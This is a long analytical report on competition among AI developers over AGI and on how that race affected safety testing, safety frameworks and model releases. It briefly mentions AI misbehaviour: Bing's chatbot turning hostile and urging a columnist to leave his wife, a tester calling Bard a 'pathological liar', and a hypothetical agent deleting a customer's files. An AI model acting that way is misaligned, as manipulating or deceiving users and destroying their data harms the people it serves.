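Eighteen months later, an analyst told Fortune (2025) that Meta's models had "seemingly stalled" while its rivals' kept improving. By then Zuckerberg had raised the goal to superintelligence. In a memo of 30 June 2025, he told staff that it was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta "to lead the way". He put all of the company's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Meta had hired the organisation's head, Alexandr Wang, as part of a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI.

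A month later Zuckerberg published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), in which he said the company would focus on "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone". He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be retreating from its earlier promise.

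### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Since 2010, DeepMind had wanted to be the first company to build AGI, Demis Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). After ChatGPT, the rest of Google took up the goal too, and the company put its researchers and chips into a single laboratory. Google co-founder Sergey Brin went back to programming and worked on Gemini. In February 2025 he wrote to the Gemini staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it if they worked harder. He recommended working 60 hours a week and coming to the office at least every weekday. The New York Times, which obtained the memo, reported that it did not change Google's official office attendance policy.

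Microsoft came to the goal later because its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI independently. The two companies removed that restriction in October 2025. On 6 November Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who led Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works for people and stays within limits they set. The timing suggests that Microsoft's leaders had been waiting for permission, or at least wanted to depend less on OpenAI as soon as they could.

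Amazon's executives have talked about AGI much less, but they have named a department after it. In 2023 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, put Rohit Prasad, previously Alexa's chief scientist, in charge of a team for "artificial general intelligence" that built large language models. In December 2024 Amazon opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco to work on agents, with staff from a start-up called Adept. A year later Jassy combined the AGI team with the teams designing chips and quantum computers. Amazon sells the AGI team's models, called Nova, through its cloud as ordinary commercial products, so the team's name is weak evidence that Amazon has AGI as a distinct goal.

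### DeepSeek and Alibaba

In April 2023 High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares, announced a new research group to work on AGI. The group became DeepSeek that summer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that its aim was AGI. In a second interview, in 2024, he said that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money and would concentrate on research rather than applications. He said its obstacle was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

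Pressure from customers and investors doesn't explain DeepSeek well, because it had little need to please either. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT existed, so Liang was evidently interested in large-scale AI already, though ChatGPT may have affected when he started DeepSeek.

Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's largest cloud business, had plainer commercial reasons. It can profit from selling cloud services to companies pursuing AGI, even if somebody else builds it. In February 2025, the month after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that pursuing AGI was now the company's main objective in AI. He expected AGI to influence or take over work that accounts for about half of the world's economic output. Days later Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and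 AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. By September Wu was calling AGI only the beginning and superintelligence the final goal.

### The competition for researchers

Competition for researchers can push a company towards AGI even when it has no customers to lose. OpenAI and DeepMind were already bidding for the same people in 2015. In 2025, Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which still had no product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, refused, and Meta hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

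Pay rose quickly. By early 2024 Google was reportedly giving some researchers more than $1 million in shares to stop them leaving for OpenAI, according to Kahn. In his June 2025 memo Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined Meta from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman described the reported offers of $100 million as rumours, and Altman, who had an interest in making Meta look desperate, had helped spread them. But OpenAI was clearly alarmed. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and the company began to revise its pay.

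Such offers can make sense when a company spends enough on compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $20 billion a year on training and experiments, and a researcher has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to make this work 5% more efficient. The improvement would save $1 billion a year, so the researcher is worth an expected $100 million a year. If the developer doubled its spending on compute, that value would double. Zuckerberg made a similar argument when he said that researchers' pay was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres, as quoted by The Information. This calculation leaves out the benefit of slowing a competitor down by hiring its researchers.

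Researchers want compute as well as money, because when a company has too few chips, they have to wait to test ideas. Zuckerberg implied that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than other companies. Kahn noted in support that Meta, unlike Google and Microsoft, had no cloud customers to share its Nvidia chips with. Zuckerberg also gave his top researchers no deadlines, saying in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), "Me setting a deadline for them isn't going to help."

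An ambitious goal also helps with recruitment, because people with several very large offers can choose the most interesting work. A company that names AGI as its goal is telling them that it will train the largest models and pay for research that may not lead to a product soon. Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that it was important to talk about general intelligence because many of the best researchers "want to work on the more ambitious problems". Kahn interpreted the whole announcement as a message to researchers that Meta no longer thought AGI was technobabble and wanted to hire them.

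If companies name AGI as their goal to recruit researchers, the goal can spread without any executive coming to believe that AGI is near. Once several employers offer researchers the chance to work on AGI, a company that offers only work on better advertising tools will struggle to hire. But Meta named AGI as its goal in early 2024 and was still making enormous pay offers in 2025, which suggests that the goal alone was not enough to attract researchers.

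Researchers who leave can also become competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI lab FAIR, left at the end of 2025 to start a company based on a different approach to AI. Founders take some knowledge with them, and their companies bid for the same researchers and chips. Investors encourage this by funding well-known researchers before their new companies have built anything. Hassabis called some of these first investments "a bit frothy" in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview with Kantrowitz.

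### Hassabis's slower path

Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The video journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in an April 2026 interview, transcribed by Versolexis, and asked what the change after ChatGPT had gained and lost.

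He answered that the best scientists would have worked together on the last steps to AGI, in an international effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if this took "a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, companies would have built specialised systems like AlphaFold, so that people could have new medicines and materials without waiting for AGI. A company that sells general models, by contrast, pursues these benefits and general intelligence at the same time.

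Hassabis gave two reasons why this didn't happen. Language was much easier for AI than even optimists had expected. Then ChatGPT became far more popular than the leading laboratories had expected. He said the result was a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", as well as competition between the United States and China.

He also conceded several points to the other side. Faster progress helps the good uses of AI too. The public can use AI that is perhaps only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and society can adjust gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss. These benefits are substantial, and the last two concern safety. A secretive 20-year project might have understood its systems better in theory but known much less about how people would use them.

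Hassabis has said he likes nothing better than a commercial battle, and he responded to ChatGPT's launch with "This is war", according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). He told Fortune he was very proud of getting Google to release products quickly again. But he said at a London event that he had a "gnawing feeling" that reaching AGI safely was much more important than the commercial race. In June 2026 he was still worried about a race to the bottom and wanted regulation that could keep up, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported.

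Hassabis's account is good evidence of how the pressure felt to someone running a leading laboratory, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT. DeepMind was ahead in 2015 and wanted to be first, so Hassabis would also have kept his lead in a slower world. He sold DeepMind to Google partly because Google's computers would help him reach AGI sooner. The CERN plan also needed everyone else to agree, and Hassabis told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least minimum standards, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). OpenAI's founders had set up their company because they did not trust Google with AGI, so they were unlikely partners even before there was a market.

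### Strategy or marketing

A company can announce AGI as its goal without committing much to it. Signs that it means it include actions it would not take if it only wanted to sell better products, such as spending heavily on research that current customers don't pay for, giving researchers authority over product managers, or giving up income to free up staff and chips. Meta and OpenAI have done some of these things.

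| Test | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $14.3 billion for the Scale AI deal, very high pay and hundreds of thousands of chips | $34 billion in total spending in 2025, on revenue of $13 billion |
| Reorganisation | Moved research closer to products in 2024, then put all AI work under a superintelligence group in 2025 | Moved staff to ChatGPT in December 2025, delaying some work on agents |
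| Income or products given up | No major product | Postponed advertising, then announced plans for it within weeks |

Meta's spending and reorganisation suggest that it is serious about superintelligence, but both are hard to interpret. Meta can also use its chips to select advertisements and recommend videos, and its first reorganisation brought research closer to products. It has given up very little, because its advertising business earns more than $40 billion a quarter and can pay for everything. When Zuckerberg described what superintelligence would be for, he talked about personal AI in smart glasses, which Fortune (2025) thought did not justify the spending. Most likely, Meta has a real and expensive strategy to build the best AI products, and "superintelligence" is mainly its name for that strategy. Its decision to withhold its best models from open release doesn't settle the matter,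 because a company could do that either out of concern for safety or to protect a product.

OpenAI's spending is easier to explain if it has a goal beyond its present products. It trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far. But when Google threatened ChatGPT, Altman protected ChatGPT first, even though this set back work on agents somewhat. OpenAI appears to want AGI and to believe that it can get there only by keeping its customers. If so, in any given month it will look much like an ordinary software company.

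Hassabis proposed a simpler test at Davos in January 2026. Referring to OpenAI, he asked why a company that believes AGI is around the corner would "bother with ads then?" He said Google had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. The test is too strict, because a company that expects AGI in five years still has to pay for compute until then. Google's search advertisements have paid for DeepMind's research for over a decade. Advertising would be better evidence that a company doubts AGI is near if the company moved researchers from AGI to advertising.

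A company's marketing can also become its strategy. If a company recruits people by promising AGI research, and gives them the chips and freedom to do it, it will lose many of them if it later abandons that research. Zuckerberg may have started using the term to attract researchers, but after hiring them he had to give them something like the project he had advertised.

### How the definition of AGI moved

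The goal changed as models improved. At the end of 2025 Altman told Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree that "we've sort of whooshed by AGI" and were moving towards superintelligence. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis, he replied, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," and said he did not want AGI to become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

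Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to invent a new kind of art, as Picasso did, and come up with a theory like general relativity, not just solve a problem someone else had posed. He would also require physical skill, which robots still lacked. Kantrowitz suggested that most people would call this superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done each of these things. But no one person has done all of them, and requiring one system to equal Einstein, Picasso and an elite athlete sets a far higher standard than OpenAI's Charter does. A high standard also suited Google because no competitor could claim to have met it already.

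OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left readers to decide whether the model qualified. OpenAI did not officially call it AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

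Journalists covering the launch used different definitions of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is about economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI has used both definitions. A model could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to do most jobs, many of which require manual work.

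Astra could operate software on its own to draft a tax return, lay out a circuit board and format a legal contract. It also helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. In 2022 many people would probably have called such a system AGI. The Charter's standard is harder to check because it requires comparing the model with workers across most of the economy, which a launch demonstration cannot do. Astra would not meet Hassabis's standard because it lacks the physical skills he requires.

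Brockman's remark had little financial effect because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. It also did not slow down OpenAI or its competitors. Days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the companies as racing towards superintelligence.

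## How competition affected safety testing and release

A developer that expects to lose customers to a rival's model has a reason to spend less time testing its own. Before a release, testers try to get the model to help with tasks like making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer then adds safeguards, and the testers try to get around them. Doing this thoroughly can take months.

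Companies wrote much more safety policy during the years of competition that followed ChatGPT's release. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. It is harder to establish whether companies keep to these policies when a rival is close behind.

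### Bing and Bard

Within days of the new Bing's launch in February 2023, its chatbot turned hostile towards some users. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited each one to five questions. Published transcripts leave little doubt about this behaviour, but the role of competition is less certain. Microsoft wanted to launch before Google and had evidently not tested enough long conversations, though a company that took more time might have missed the same fault.

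Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of the company's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision together and had approved only a limited experiment, with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Neither chatbot was capable enough to help much with a catastrophe, so both companies mainly risked embarrassing themselves and giving users bad advice.

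### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it launched that May. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

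A member of the team responsible for the tests gave the Post OpenAI's side, also anonymously. He said a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, by then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team had rehearsed, and had evaluators waiting in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He admitted it was "just not the best way to do it", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

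Both sides agree that the testing took a week, which makes this the best evidence of shortened testing at any leading developer. They disagree about how much it mattered. Even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass, so the launch probably put few people in danger. But OpenAI had warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time, and it is hard to object to a launch that a company has already planned to celebrate. The fallback plan partly addresses this concern, because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result and still kept its launch date.

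OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may explain the date, but the Post's sources did not say that a competitor had caused the rush. OpenAI published a full account of the tests, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a new model. The sources said the cause was competition, because OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’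 AI push* thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). All of these articles rely on the same eight people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The sources' complaint about thoroughness is more worrying than their complaint about time. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training in subjects such as biology, which can reveal how much help a determined criminal could get by training a model the same way. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers had also assessed "checkpoints", which are versions of a model still in training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, that automated tests had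 made the work more efficient, and that no standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, and OpenAI had to devise many of its tests and safeguards. By 2025 it could reuse many of them. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence".

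More frequent releases can shorten each model's testing even if nobody decides to test less. A team that can do 24 weeks of testing a year could spend all of them on one model, but only three weeks each on eight. Each of the eight may need less testing because it is only a small step from the one before. But the last could still be far more capable than the first, and none would have had the long testing that a new generation would get.

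Anthropic has described a related problem in its own testing. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. The results are not enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but it wrote that more powerful models are available before such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). A developer in this position can complete all its planned tests and still not know whether the model it is releasing is dangerous.

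### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI also wrote in its April 2025 update that it might lower its own standards, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

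OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this. It must then judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

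When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model is safe enough to release, it takes into account the risk already posed by other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this judgement as it does to a formal change in its safety requirements. A competitor's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's own release look more acceptable, even if those requirements stay the same.

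Google DeepMind takes a similar approach with fewer conditions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when they decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if that protection matches what other companies do for similar models. The passage does not require Google to announce that a rival influenced the decision, or to stay ahead of that rival.

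The reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a criminal sends the same dangerous request to two companies' models, whose safeguards fail independently. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that at least one model helps.

| | Rival blocks 90% of such requests | Rival blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Own model blocks 95% | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Own model blocks 10% | 91% | 99% |

If the rival is careful, weakening the safeguards from 95% to 10% raises the criminal's chance of success by 76.5 percentage points. If the rival is careless, it raises the chance by only 8.5 points, because the criminal would probably have got help from the rival anyway. In the second case, a company that considers only its own effect on the world can reasonably conclude that strict safeguards are no longer worth much.

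But once both companies block only 10%, each can make the same argument about the other, and neither can do much good by improving alone. If one restores its safeguards, the criminal still succeeds 91% of the time until the other does too. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor helps less than it seems to, because OpenAI could keep it by blocking 15%. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk is stricter, but its own leaders decide whether the company has met it.

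These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competitors' behaviour to affect their own standards, but not that OpenAI or Google has lowered a safeguard because of a rival. The April 2026 version of Google's framework raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, but Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

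### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had originally gone further than either company by committing to pause development and release if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before Anthropic had adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following its industry recommendations "unilaterally".

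Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved much harder than the company expected, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might need later were also beyond the ability of any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic would face this last problem even if it had no competitors.

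The new policy still includes promises to delay "highly capable" models, such as one that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, but these promises depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
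| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation where a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most and the one that people who worry about an AI race fear most. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table does not cover, which leaves the decision to Anthropic at the time.

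Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change, but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that the old promise was always conditional. Since October 2024 Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. The company kept all its existing safeguards and began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it used only internally.

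They also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic had let many people believe that the promise was binding. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark said that the leading companies had stalled regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place."

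Anthropic's change is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company named competition as the reason in the policy itself. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when speaking to Business Insider. This explanation is plausible, though it is also convenient for a company that wants fewer restrictions. The change was to a promise about the future, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

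### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release because it considered the model too good at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such a report without offering the model commercially. *The Deferral Trap* says the company had no intention of releasing the model to the public.

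Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that they could use it to find weaknesses in their own products before attackers had a similar model. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in Anthropic's reputation for safety, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). By 22 May the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*.

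The restriction did not last long. On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). It released Claude Fable 5 publicly on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The new model had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic had not designed to be "safe for general use" (*Behold Mythos!*).

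Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted they would block some harmless requests. Customers dislike such interruptions, so the company was accepting a commercial cost. But some measures protected Anthropic itself. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company had also added a system to detect people copying the model through distillation. Another system secretly made Fable 5 less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model.

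A nine-week delay is significant in a market where a new model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. It gave software companies a real chance to repair their products. The decision to wait was easier than some others would be because the danger was immediate and easy to demonstrate, and the likely victims included large companies that Anthropic does business with. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, so a wide release of a larger model might have been difficult anyway. Anthropic says better safeguards made the June release possible, and no public evidence shows how much competition influenced the date.

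OpenAI slowed down that summer too. It had recently suffered a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

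OpenAI had strong reasons not to pause, because it had fixed commitments for compute and Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue. The pause is therefore better evidence of caution than a statement of principles would be, although the company was also repairing a failure that had already happened. Sixteen days after the announcement, it released Astra to a limited group of organisations. This case and Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022 show that a developer facing competition can hold a model back for weeks or months. No developer has yet had to decide whether to hold one back for a year.

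### The case for gradual release

OpenAI argues that releasing models gradually is itself a safety measure because society can adjust to each step and users find faults that testers miss, two points Hassabis conceded. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) said this "iterative deployment" had helped it improve its safety work.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the argument for public release. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, 50 testers who have 100 conversations each have about a 5% chance of seeing it at all. A million public conversations would produce it about ten times. No affordable amount of private testing would be as good at finding rare faults as a public release.

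Finding faults through public use also exposes the public to them. When Bing's chatbot declared its love to a columnist, Microsoft could limit conversations the next day, and nobody had suffered much harm. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, even one failure may be too many. Learning from public use therefore works best for problems that are common, visible and reversible. Developers wrote their safety frameworks to prevent other kinds of problems.

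A release also speeds up rivals, as Google's response to ChatGPT showed. Competitors can train their own models on a public model's outputs, and may hurry a launch to win back users. Nobody has measured how much experience a release gives society or how much sooner it brings the next big advance. If, for example, it gave society six months' experience of a new ability but brought the next advance forward by eight months, people would understand AI better but have less time to prepare for what comes next.

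OpenAI's argument supports small steps, which a developer can take slowly and without giving everyone access at once. Project Glasswing let defenders adapt before attackers had access. Rivals still learned what a model could now do, so a restricted release reduces the pressure on them without removing it.

### What customers pay for

Competition can also make AI safer, because customers do not want products that harm them. A bank will stop using a coding agent that deletes its files, and a developer that can prevent this has something valuable to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces give companies a reason to prevent product faults like this, but much less reason to prevent catastrophic accidents that injure third parties. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, so his employer could benefit, but the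 distinction between harm to customers and harm to third parties is standard in economics.

The threat of lawsuits only partly solves the problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, a $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk would save society an expected $2.5 billion. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it an expected $250 million, a quarter of the price. A careful company might buy the safeguard anyway, but it would then have $1 billion less than a careless rival to spend on its next model.

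Customers also sometimes reward a company for its principles. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. However, downloads do not necessarily bring in revenue, and a dispute with the Pentagon attracts far more attention than three extra weeks of testing would. Most customers cannot tell whether a developer has done the extra testing, so they have little ability to reward it.

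### What data would show a trend

The evidence of shortened testing comes mainly from two newspaper investigations of OpenAI. Both rely on anonymous sources who were unhappy with what they saw, and employees at a company where testing went well have little reason to talk to reporters. The reports are still credible, because OpenAI confirmed the most important fact in the first and did not deny the second's claim that testing had become faster. They support the conclusion that OpenAI rushed some tests, probably in part because of competition. They cannot show how much testing changed across the industry.

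To measure how competition affected safety testing, researchers would need comparable records for every major model since before ChatGPT. The records would have to show when testers first received the version that the developer later released, how many hours they spent on it, which tests they completed and when the model launched. Researchers would also have to compare similar models, since a small update needs less testing than a new generation. Elapsed time is a poor measure by itself because automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks. A more revealing measure would be how often developers dropped a planned test, or changed or delayed a launch because of a result.

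Finding out whether competition shortened safety testing would require comparing how long developers test similar models when a rival is about to launch and when the market is quiet. If they test for less time before a rival's launch, competition is the most likely explanation. Better tools are a more plausible explanation if testing has become shorter at the same rate in both situations. Developers already have the records that would settle this, and could publish most of the dates without revealing how their models work.

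Such records would also show whether the law has changed anything. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its voluntary policy for practices that go beyond them. A developer cannot relax a legal requirement because a competitor ignores it, as it can with a voluntary rule.

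## What models and experiments say about racing

Only developers have the records that would show whether a rival's launch makes them test less. Economists and philosophers have worked out what competing developers would do under stated assumptions, and researchers have had people and language models act out an AI race. Most of the theoretical work looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A race can have such an equilibrium even if every player dislikes it.

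### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety doesn't matter because they never finish.

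A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI first, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI first. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have a high e without hating each other if each expects the winner to take the whole market.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, two teams usually differ in capability by more than either could gain by abandoning safety. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and a small difference in risk-taking decides the race.

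Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival to a working AI is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

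s = μ/(en).

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and taking fewer precautions makes it more likely to win. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, capability can affect the race as much as skipping precautions, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With four teams, the level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If every team took full precautions, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and there would be no disasters.

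### When knowing more is dangerous

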